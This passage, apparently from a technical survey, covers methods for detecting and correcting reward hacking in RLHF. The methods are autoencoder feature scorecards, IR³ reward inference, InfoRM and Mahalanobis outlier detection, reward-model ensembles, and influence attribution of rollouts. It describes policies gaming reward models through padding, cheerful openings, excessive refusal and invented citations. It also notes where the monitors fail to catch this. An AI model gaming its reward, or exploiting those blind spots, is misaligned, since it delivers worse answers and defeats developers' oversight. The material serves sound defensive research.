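An autoencoder may have no single feature for the trait that a policy is exploiting. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) trained an ordinary autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, then looked for the feature that best matched each of several named traits, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The average correlation between trait and feature was only 0.26. Adding examples of each trait to the training raised it to 0.55, but that requires knowing the traits beforehand. If sycophancy is spread over thirty features, each may contribute too little to stand out, so a scorecard whose top features look harmless is only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

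An autoencoder may be unnecessary for traits that are already known. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppressed individual neurons whose activity tracked one of five style measures, such as length or the number of exclamation marks. They changed under 2% of the neurons. On comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another.

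Feature names also need checking, because they usually come from a language model that has read a few examples. GPT-4o described one SARM feature as being about ethical considerations, but one of the three examples for it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. A developer who trusted the name might welcome a rise in that feature while the policy was learning to end every answer with such a line.

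Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 500 features and found identical safety ratings for over 80%. This shows that both read the examples similarly, though the examples may not be typical. A harder test is to give someone only the feature's name and ask them to predict which new outputs will activate it.

### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

To apply the scorecard during training, a developer needs a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, as for the accounting shares of components. At each saved checkpoint, the policy writes several answers to every prompt with the same sampling settings, and the reward model and autoencoder process them. The quantity to rank is the change in each feature's mean contribution since the start:

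$$\Delta C_i = a_i\,\big(\bar{f}_i(t) - \bar{f}_i(0)\big)$$

Here $\bar{f}_i(t)$ is the feature's average activation over all answers at checkpoint $t$. These changes, plus the change in average reconstruction error, add up exactly to the gain in average reward. For the reward model in the bread example, the averages over a set of how-to questions might be:

| Feature | Start | Step 400 | Change |
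|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific cause | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Numbered steps | 0.40 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Cheerful opening | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.65 |
| Hedging | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| All other features | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Average score | 2.35 | 3.65 | +1.30 |

The cheerful opening accounts for half the gain. Naming a cause still contributes the most at step 400, so ranking features by contribution instead of by change would have wrongly put it first. Hedging is penalised, so it adds 0.20 because the policy does less of it. Less hedging could mean that the answers have become clearer or overconfident, so the ranking should also include penalised features that decline.

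The next step is to take the features that changed most and read the outputs that activate them most strongly. A random sample of all the outputs that activate them is also useful, since the extreme cases may be unusual. A stronger judge can then check whether those outputs are any better.

With thousands of features, some will seem to change by chance. Even if none of 16,384 features had really changed, about 22 would rise by more than three standard errors. Ranking the features on half of the prompts and checking the top-ranked ones on the other half removes most of these false positives. A large change in reconstruction error also needs attention, because the policy may be writing answers unlike any the autoencoder was trained on. Distance-based detection addresses that problem more directly.

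Processing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) instead selects the next checkpoint whose reward is at least a set amount above that of the last one selected. This concentrates the work where the reward is rising, but it can skip a period in which one feature replaces another while the total reward stays flat. Adding a few checkpoints at regular intervals would cover that case.

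In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an auditing agent dated the start of three exploits. It sampled widely spaced checkpoints to find the interval in which the suspected exploit became common, then sampled more checkpoints within that interval. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal an exploit but may date its start too late.

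### What the reward model pays for and what the policy does

Because $\Delta C_i$ multiplies a weight by a change in activation, it is large only if the reward model rewards the feature and the policy's outputs activate it more than before. A feature with a large weight and an unchanged activation may be a loophole that the policy doesn't yet exploit. The weights don't depend on the policy, so a developer can list features with large weights before training starts and read the outputs that activate them.

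In the reverse case, a feature becomes much more active even though its weight is close to zero. The policy may have learned it because it correlates with something the reward model scores highly, or because another component of the reward reinforces it.

Just finding which features change during training doesn't require a reward model. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a large model trained with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They passed the text of 900 games through a different language model with a published autoencoder and looked for features whose activation rose or fell over 25 training steps.

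One trait they found was a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. The reward covered territory, messages sent and malformed commands, so it didn't directly reward the persona. They also found that rewarded behaviour had spread to similar actions that earned no reward.

To test the findings, they gave a judge model two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and measured whether a description of a trait helped it tell which was which. Single features helped significantly in 9 of 20 cases. Groups of related features helped in 26 of 29, which suggests that grouping is one way to handle traits spread across many features.

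*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies autoencoders to the policy's own activations to estimate whether an answer is a hack while the policy is still writing it. Neither of these methods shows what the reward model rewards.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested how closely policies follow a reward model's preferences. They edited a reward model to depend less on traits such as length, then trained two policies with the original and edited versions. Both policies moved toward what the reward model scored highly. The first policy's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model, and 285 with the edited one. A separate judge rated the trained policy's answers at 4.29 out of 10 for quality with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. The second policy's answers went from 301 words to 318 with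 the original and 291 with the edited version, and their quality was almost identical.

### IR³: inferring the reward from behaviour

An outside auditor may have no access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer a substitute by comparing answers from before and after training. Their method, *contrastive inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from the exponential tilt used earlier to derive selection shares. If training maximises reward minus a KL penalty and reaches the best possible policy $\pi$, then

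$$\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for prompt $x$. An answer that training made more likely must have had a high reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer, but a guessing game makes it unnecessary.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer $y^+$ from the trained policy and four answers $y^-_j$ from the starting model. It then trains a new network $R_\theta$ to pick out the trained policy's answer by minimising

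$$-\log \frac{e^{R_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{R_\theta(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R_\theta(x,y^-_j)}}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given answer came from the trained policy is proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $Z(x)$ is the same for all five answers, so it cancels. The best possible network for this game gives each answer a score equal to its reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the network gives the right answer a score of 2 and the other four a score of 0, it assigns the right one a probability of 65%, compared with 20% by chance.

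Beigi and colleagues tested this on policies trained against five known reward models. With 50,000 pairs of answers, the inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. The inferred and true rewards agreed on 89% to 93% of the top-scoring tenth of responses, where exploits are most likely. New policies trained on the inferred rewards performed almost as well as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons with them.

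The next stage trains a sparse autoencoder on the inferred reward's last layer, with an extra penalty for errors that change the score. It then compares each feature's contribution on known exploits with its usual contribution:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\bar{H}_i$ is the average contribution on the exploits, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the autoencoder's training data. The method flags a feature if $\bar{H}_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.

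For long-winded answers, this flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For excessive refusals, it flagged 19, covering refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety.

The threshold works better for rare features than for common ones. Suppose a feature always contributes the same amount when active, and is active in a share $p$ of ordinary answers. Even if every exploit activates it, $H_i$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is above 2 only when $p$ is below 20%. A friendly tone that appears in half of ordinary answers could therefore exceed the threshold only by becoming stronger. It makes sense to compute $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ from the starting model's answers, so that an exploit doesn't count as normal once it has become widespread.

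### Detection and repair with IR³

Adding up the flagged features gives each answer a score for how much it relies on the exploit. Beigi and colleagues report the score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploiting answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of exploit, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward and rules of thumb.

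IR³'s lead was narrowest on long-winded answers, where it reached 0.88 and the rule of thumb reached 0.79. IR³ also learned from labelled examples of each exploit. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples, which would have been a stronger baseline. The abstract gives a precision above 90%, but the results tables contain no such figure.

Four methods of repair use the flagged features to retrain the policy:

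| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM, the best rival method | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Leave out the flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalise them | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap their total contribution | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Imitate the cleanest of 16 answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

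The refusal rates come from a separate experiment on overcautious models. Penalising the features worked best there too, and the model refused slightly more of the genuinely harmful requests, 91.2% compared with 89.8%. Imitation was less effective but needed only 5 to 10 GPU-hours, against 20 to 50 for the others. Changing the rewards of the flagged features changed the behaviour, which is better evidence than the detection scores that those features were related to the exploits.

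### How far to trust an inferred reward

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt if the trained policy is an exact tilt of the starting model and the data cover all possible answers. With a finite sample, however, two traits that always occur together are indistinguishable. If every answer from the trained policy is both longer and more polite, rewards for length and for politeness fit the data equally well.

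The inferred reward estimates $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how the policy has changed. It will therefore give credit to habits that were only correlated with reward, such as the tendency to follow suggested answers that Soubki and colleagues produced in their arithmetic experiment. It also can't reveal a loophole that the policy hasn't found yet. The high correlations with known rewards show that these limitations mattered little in those five tests, but an auditor without the true reward can't check whether they matter elsewhere.

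Flagging an exploit requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of it, so someone must already have found it. Without those examples, a developer can still rank the inferred reward's features by how much they differ between the two models' answers and read the outputs, though most of the top-ranked features may reflect real improvements. In this method too, GPT-4o names each feature from the 100 passages that activate it most.

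Beigi and colleagues ran the method only after training, and they call using it during a run an open problem. One obstacle is compute, because each checkpoint would need new answers and a new network. A smaller sample might be enough for a rough check, since the correlation with one of the true rewards was still 0.79 with 5,000 pairs.

A developer who has the reward model can build the scorecard from it directly and skip the inference. IR³ is more useful when the reward comes from a test suite or a judge that returns only verdicts. Such a scorer has no linear last layer to break into features, but IR³ needs only the agent's answers from before and after training.

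## Detecting outputs outside the reward model's familiar range

A feature scorecard shows how a reward model arrived at a score, but the score may still be little better than a guess if the model's training data contained few similar outputs. This problem can grow during a run because the policy's outputs change while the reward model stays the same. A developer can watch for it by measuring how far the outputs have moved from those in the reward model's training data, and how much several reward models' scores for the same output differ.

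### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote, so its errors can be much larger on answers unlike those.

Suppose the policy writes ten equally good answers to a prompt, five of them familiar to the reward model and five unfamiliar. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the familiar answers and 1 on the unfamiliar ones. Even if the errors average zero in both groups, an unfamiliar answer gets the top score about 95% of the time, and that score is usually too high. GRPO then makes that answer more likely, which is most harmful when the reward model consistently overrates answers of that kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same weakness in a simpler method, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

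Prompts can be unfamiliar too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that prompts unlike the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Leaving mathematics prompts in this stage of training lowered performance on a competition benchmark by 2%. Reward models with 72 billion parameters handled unfamiliar prompts better than smaller ones. Choosing prompts from the reward model's own dataset, as the developers did, removes this problem, but the policy's answers can still become unfamiliar to the reward model.

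### InfoRM's information bottleneck

Measuring drift requires a representation in which distance is informative. An ordinary reward model's internal numbers record many things that hardly affect the score, so an answer can lie far from the others just because its topic is rare. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that discards most of this extra information. Its training objective is

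$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text of two answers, $Y$ is which one people preferred, and $S$ is the reward model's representation of them. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term encourages a representation that predicts people's preferences, and the second penalises anything else it records about the text. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty and has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy.

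Nobody can compute these terms exactly for long texts, so InfoRM optimises an approximation. For each answer, an encoder outputs the means and standard deviations of about 128 normal distributions. InfoRM samples one number from each, and a small decoder turns these numbers into a reward. The training loss is the usual preference loss plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the answer's distributions and standard normal ones.

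A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer carries no information and incurs no penalty. Moving its mean to 2 for some answer adds a penalty of 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the encoder will learn to do this only if it reduces the prediction loss by at least that much.

The bottleneck seems to help most on unfamiliar data. In a later comparison using Llama 2 7B, InfoRM and a standard reward model were almost equally accurate on helpfulness data similar to their training set (73.7% and 73.6%), but on the broader RewardBench, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model scored 64.9%. With the newer Qwen2.5 7B, the RewardBench gap was smaller, with InfoRM at 78.5% and the standard model at 77.3%.

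### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper also introduced a measure of drift, the *Cluster Separation Index*. It takes three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters in InfoRM's representation, and find the centre of each cluster $C_i$.
2. Measure the straight-line distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest answer written by the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add up the results:

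$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 from the nearest starting answer, and 10 answers form a second cluster at a distance of 5, the index is (90 × 0.2) + (10 × 5) = 68, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster. Because the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of answers, so every checkpoint needs the same number of answers.

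Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on conversations about being helpful and harmless. With a standard reward model, the index on helpfulness prompts jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while with InfoRM it remained much lower. Outliers appeared at the same time as the jump. In their plots, most answers that GPT-4 judged over-optimised lay well away from the starting model's answers.

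According to the InfoRM paper, the index fails on reward models without the bottleneck, because outliers there correlate only weakly with over-optimised answers. However, the policy being monitored can train on any reward model. In the run where the index jumped, the policy trained on a standard reward model and InfoRM only measured its answers. A developer with an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM as a separate monitor. The paper also states that the index reacts with some delay and needs fresh answers to a set of test prompts.

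### Clusters that gain both share and reward

The index ignores the reward, so a distant cluster that scores badly, and will probably disappear, counts as much as one that training is reinforcing. It is easy to add the reward. Cluster the answers from several checkpoints together, so that the clusters keep the same meaning throughout, and record each cluster's share of the answers $p_c$ and its average reward $R_c$. With $\bar{R}(0)$ for the average reward at the start, cluster $c$ contributes

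$$G_c = p_c(t)\,\big[R_c(t) - \bar{R}(0)\big] - p_c(0)\,\big[R_c(0) - \bar{R}(0)\big]$$

to the gain by checkpoint $t$. These contributions add up to the total gain, so they do for regions what accounting shares do for components.

Suppose the average reward rises from 2.0 to 2.5, while one cluster grows from 1% to 15% of answers and its own average rises from 3.0 to 4.0. Measured against the starting average of 2.0, the cluster contributes 0.15 × 2.0 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.29, more than half of the gain. Someone should read those answers first, whether or not they are far from the starting model's answers.

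### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, although answers may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. In the October 2025 version of the work, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes this variation into account:

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

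Here $s$ is an answer's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting model's answers. If the directions are uncorrelated, the formula divides the deviation from the mean in each direction by that direction's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

Take two uncorrelated directions with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2:

| Answer | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Chance of a value this large |
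|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 + 25 = 26 | 0.0002% |
| (2, 0.2) | 2.01 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8% |

The first answer is five standard deviations out in a direction where the starting model's answers barely vary. The second is farther away in ordinary distance but only mildly unusual.

Miao and colleagues show that the largest plausible error in the reward grows in proportion to the Mahalanobis distance, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and that a few other conditions hold. If the answers in the preference data hardly vary in some direction, the data barely constrain the weight for that direction, so an answer that moves far along it could get almost any score. InfoRM's actual decoder is a small neural network, so the proof motivates the method more than it guarantees that the bound holds for InfoRM.

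The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) of a checkpoint is the share of the policy's answers that are outliers. An answer is an outlier if a $D^2$ at least as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time under a chi-squared distribution, which $D^2$ follows when the starting model's answers are normally distributed. The cutoff for $D^2$ is 9.2 when the representation has two numbers and about 168 when it has 128.

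In principle, MOP should be 1% for the starting model, but real answers aren't exactly normally distributed. Miao and colleagues improve the fit by discarding extreme starting answers. This makes the remaining answers look less varied and may raise the false alarm rate. A sensible baseline would be the MOP computed on a fresh set of the starting model's answers.

### What the experiments support

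Miao and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked consistently had much larger distances than other answers. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with a standard reward model. In a comparison on one model and dataset, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary distance, and cosine distance, which is based on the angle between representations, was close to zero for nearly all answers. In this version too, they found that outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking.

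The results are consistent across models, but GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which are all blatant faults. An answer with one invented citation would have counted as normal, so the experiments don't show whether the distance would detect it. Because the separation is shown in plots, it is also hard to say how many hacked answers a given cutoff would miss.

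With a standard reward model, using MOP to decide when to stop training produced a better policy, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty did.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM and this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained with InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with the rest tied. The gap was smaller on helpfulness prompts, at 28.2% to 24.2%. MOP stayed low with the penalty, but this is weak evidence that exploitation had stopped, because training directly reduced the same distance. A developer who adopts the penalty needs a different measure to monitor exploitation.

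### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. The models should give similar scores to answers that resemble their training data, but they may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar ones.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on such ensembles. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The more cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that ensemble members can share failure modes.

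Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble does not reveal errors they all share. If each model's error is $b + e_k$, where $b$ is common to all the models and $e_k$ is specific to model $k$, disagreement depends only on the $e_k$. For example, if five reward models all overrate long answers by one point, that error causes no disagreement. Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same preference data, because they will pick up the same biases from it.

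Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big) \approx \bar{r} - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here $r_k$ are the scores of the $K$ members, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma^2$ are their mean and variance, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. They suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the policy's KL penalty. The approximation is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution.

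Otherwise, the approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score an answer 4 and two score it 0, for a mean of 3.2. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 1.5 and the approximation gives 1.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives 0.2, but the approximation gives −11, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but recommend the approximation by default, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members.

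A developer can monitor disagreement without changing the reward. They can log its average at each checkpoint, and can also substitute it for $g$ in the covariance formula used earlier for selection shares. If answers with more disagreement have higher advantages than other answers to the same prompt, the next update will tend to push the policy towards them, so the covariance gives a warning before the average has moved much. The same calculation works for Mahalanobis distance.

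### Discounting uncertain rewards

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, get an estimate of uncertainty from a single reward model. It predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, and they use held-out data to adjust the ranges so that about 90% contain the true rating. A wide range marks an unreliable score. They then shrink GRPO's advantage accordingly:

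$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$ comes from the width of the answer's range, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the group's variance minus the average noise variance.

In their example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. Of the four answers, a concise, useful one scores 8, and a long, repetitive one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean score is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one 1.66.

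Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the others. The formula cuts the padded answer's advantage to 0.40, but the useful answer's advantage falls to −0.22. The inflated score still counts fully towards the mean, so the method weakens the reward for padding without correcting the penalty for being useful.

The evidence so far covers prediction, not training. On one dataset of helpfulness ratings, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings for the half of answers with the narrowest ranges, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on a random half. The best rival method reached 53%. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in live training to future work. They also warn that the ranges may become unreliable under severe drift, because they are adjusted using data from the original distribution. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant to handle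 unfamiliar answers.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents on rewards discounted according to disagreement among value estimates and among simulated human annotators. The method reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot control, not language models. It assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty, so it would miss a bias shared by all the estimates and annotators.

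### R2M: updating the reward model during the run

A developer can try to keep the reward model up to date instead of avoiding unfamiliar answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called R2M. As the policy writes each answer, R2M saves the hidden states of the policy's last layer, which are the internal numbers the policy uses to predict the next token. A small added network combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation before computing the score, and their influence grows as training proceeds.

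After each policy update, R2M retrains only the added network and the final scoring layer. It needs no new human labels because, for each prompt, it treats the answer the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one scored lowest as rejected.

In one set of experiments with LLaMA3 8B, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, from 30.2% to 38.2%. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

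R2M makes monitoring harder in one respect because the scoring changes at every step, so a developer should also score each checkpoint with a frozen copy of the original reward model. Because the reward model supplies its own labels, responses with a trait it already overrates could win most of the comparisons, which would reinforce the overrating. The gain in accuracy suggests that this wasn't the main effect in these experiments, but it could still have happened for a particular trait.

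### When unfamiliar answers are better

A policy that has improved will also write answers that the starting model would not have written. The policy trained with R2M moved farther from its starting point in KL divergence than the ordinary policy did, and it produced better answers. A reward can also stay reliable while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge's rewards against an answer key for all 25,600 answers in a run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout.

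Researchers should therefore use distance or disagreement to choose which answers to check, not to decide whether to penalise them. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that learn from recorded data. Its method uses a learned model of the environment to sort unfamiliar actions into beneficial and harmful ones, then encourages the beneficial ones and suppresses the rest.

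For a language model, a reference judge can separate real improvements from exploits by comparing outliers with ordinary answers to the same prompts. It should start with the outliers that the reward model scored highest. If the outliers are better, the reward model needs new preference data on answers like them. If they score higher but are no better, the policy is exploiting the reward.

### When overpaid answers look familiar

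A low outlier rate does not rule out exploitation. ChatGPT's goblins were common words in otherwise normal answers, so a distance measure might well have missed them. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies whose answers were closer to the reward model's training data exploited it more. This evidence is weak because they compared only three settings and the paper's text and figures contradict each other.

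MOP can also miss a change that affects every answer. If answers are normally distributed and training shifts them all by one standard deviation in one of InfoRM's 128 directions, MOP rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. The average position in that direction is much more sensitive. With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the same shift is about 22 times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. It therefore makes sense to log the average in each direction as well as the share of outliers.

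Even a clear shift in the average doesn't show whether the reward model scores the change too highly. If someone can name the trait that changed, a matched comparison will show whether that trait raises the reward. If nobody can, the feature scorecard may help identify it. Either way, a reference judge still has to determine whether answers with the trait are better.

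## Tracing a policy update to the rollouts behind it

Component shares, feature scorecards and distance measures show what kind of output is gaining reward. To correct the next update, a developer also needs to know which rollouts in the batch are responsible. Sorting the batch by reward is a poor way to find them, because saturated components add to the reward without affecting the update, and training on one rollout changes the probability of others.

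### Influence and its first-order estimate

A rollout's *influence* on a target is the difference between the target's value after an update that includes the rollout and its value after the same update without it. The target $f(\theta)$ can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the policy's weights $\theta$, such as the expected score on one component. Repeating the update once for every rollout would take far too much compute, so researchers approximate the influence.

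Let $g_i$ be the gradient from rollout $i$, meaning the direction in which training on it pushes the weights. An update with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta \sum_i g_i$. If the step is small, the target changes by about

$$\Delta f \approx \eta \sum_i \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i$$

Each rollout's estimated influence is its term in this sum, $I_i = \eta\, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i$. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The influence is positive if the rollout pushes the weights in a direction that raises the target.

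Suppose a policy has two weights, the step size is 0.01, and a batch contains three answers to medical questions. The gradient of the citation component is (1, 2), and the gradient of the reference reward is (−1, 1).

| Rollout | Its gradient | Influence on citation component | Influence on reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| B | (−1, 2) | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −0.02 | +0.02 |
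| Whole batch | (0, 3) | +0.06 | +0.03 |

Rollout A contributes more to the citation component than any other rollout and lowers the reference reward, as one would expect if it cited invented sources. The totals don't show this because both targets still rise. Without A, the citation component would rise by only 0.01 and the reference reward by 0.05.

### Choosing one component as the target

To trace a component $k$, a developer can use this target:

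$$f_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_{k,j} - \bar{r}_k)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)$$

$r_{k,j}$ is rollout $j$'s score on the component, $\bar{r}_k$ is the average score for the same prompt, and $n$ is the number of rollouts. The gradient of $f_k$, evaluated at the weights that produced the rollouts, is the usual estimate of the gradient of the expected component score.

If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, a rollout's own gradient is its advantage $A_i$ times the gradient of its log-probability. Its influence is then

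$$I_i = \frac{\eta A_i}{n} \sum_j (r_{k,j} - \bar{r}_k)\, K_{ij}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the log-probability gradients of rollouts $i$ and $j$. It measures how much making answer $i$ more likely also makes answer $j$ more likely. If training on a rollout affected only that rollout, and all the $K_{ii}$ were equal, the influences would add up to a multiple of the covariance between the component and the advantage, which is the basis of selection shares. Influence divides that covariance among the rollouts and adds the spillover between them. Because of the spillover, an answer with no citations can still feed the citation component, if it has a high advantage and its gradient resembles those of answers with many citations.

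Replacing the component scores with reference scores gives the second target in the example. The sum over $j$ can run over a sample of the batch, so the reference judge doesn't have to grade every rollout. The rollouts to read first are those with a high influence on the component and a negative or negligible influence on the reference reward.

If a habit is spread over thousands of rollouts, as ChatGPT's goblin habit probably was, no single rollout will stand out. Adding up the influences of all rollouts that share a trait or lie in the same region should work better.

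Removing a rollout in GRPO takes care because each advantage depends on the whole group. In the earlier group with three rewards of 0.80 and one of 0.81, the three lower-reward rollouts have advantages of −0.58. If a developer drops the fourth rollout and keeps those advantages, the update will push the policy away from three ordinary answers. Recomputing the advantages sets all three to zero. The gradient estimate leaves out this change because it treats the other advantages as fixed.

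### Attributing one round of PPO

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops influence estimates for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, the current policy fills a buffer with new experience, and the algorithm then takes many small gradient steps on that buffer, with clipping as in GRPO. A second network, the critic, predicts future reward, and an action's advantage is roughly how much better it turned out than the critic predicted.

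Each round also affects what the policy does in the next one, and that effect is hard to trace. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing each round separately, while the buffer is fixed. Their main target has the same form as $f_k$, with PPO's advantages in place of the centred component scores.

In a small grid world, the most harmful records usually had inaccurate advantages. In some, the critic had led the algorithm to reward moves away from the goal. In a driving simulator, an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from situations similar to the one being tested. Once the agent had learned the behaviour, most influences were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise. The best batches for tracing an exploit are therefore those from the period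 when it was growing.

Dropping harmful records before each update let agents match standard PPO with 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six control tasks. Scoring a buffer took a quarter of a second or less. Dropping every record with negative influence often worked worse than dropping only some, probably because the effects of removing several records aren't additive.

They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The filter removed about half of the 256 rollouts in each round, and the model needed a third as many rounds and 17% as much time to match standard PPO. The improvement also held on other prompts when measured with a different classifier.

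However, this filter would not have caught exploitation of the classifier, because its target came from the same reward used in training. A rollout that exploited the classifier would have had a positive influence and stayed in the batch. Finding such rollouts requires a target based on a reference reward or on a reward component suspected of being exploited.

Hu and colleagues also note that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

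### Following the effect into later rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a counterfactual definition: how much the target would change by the end of training if one use of one sample were removed and the rest of the training replayed. The replay includes any change in what later policies sample.

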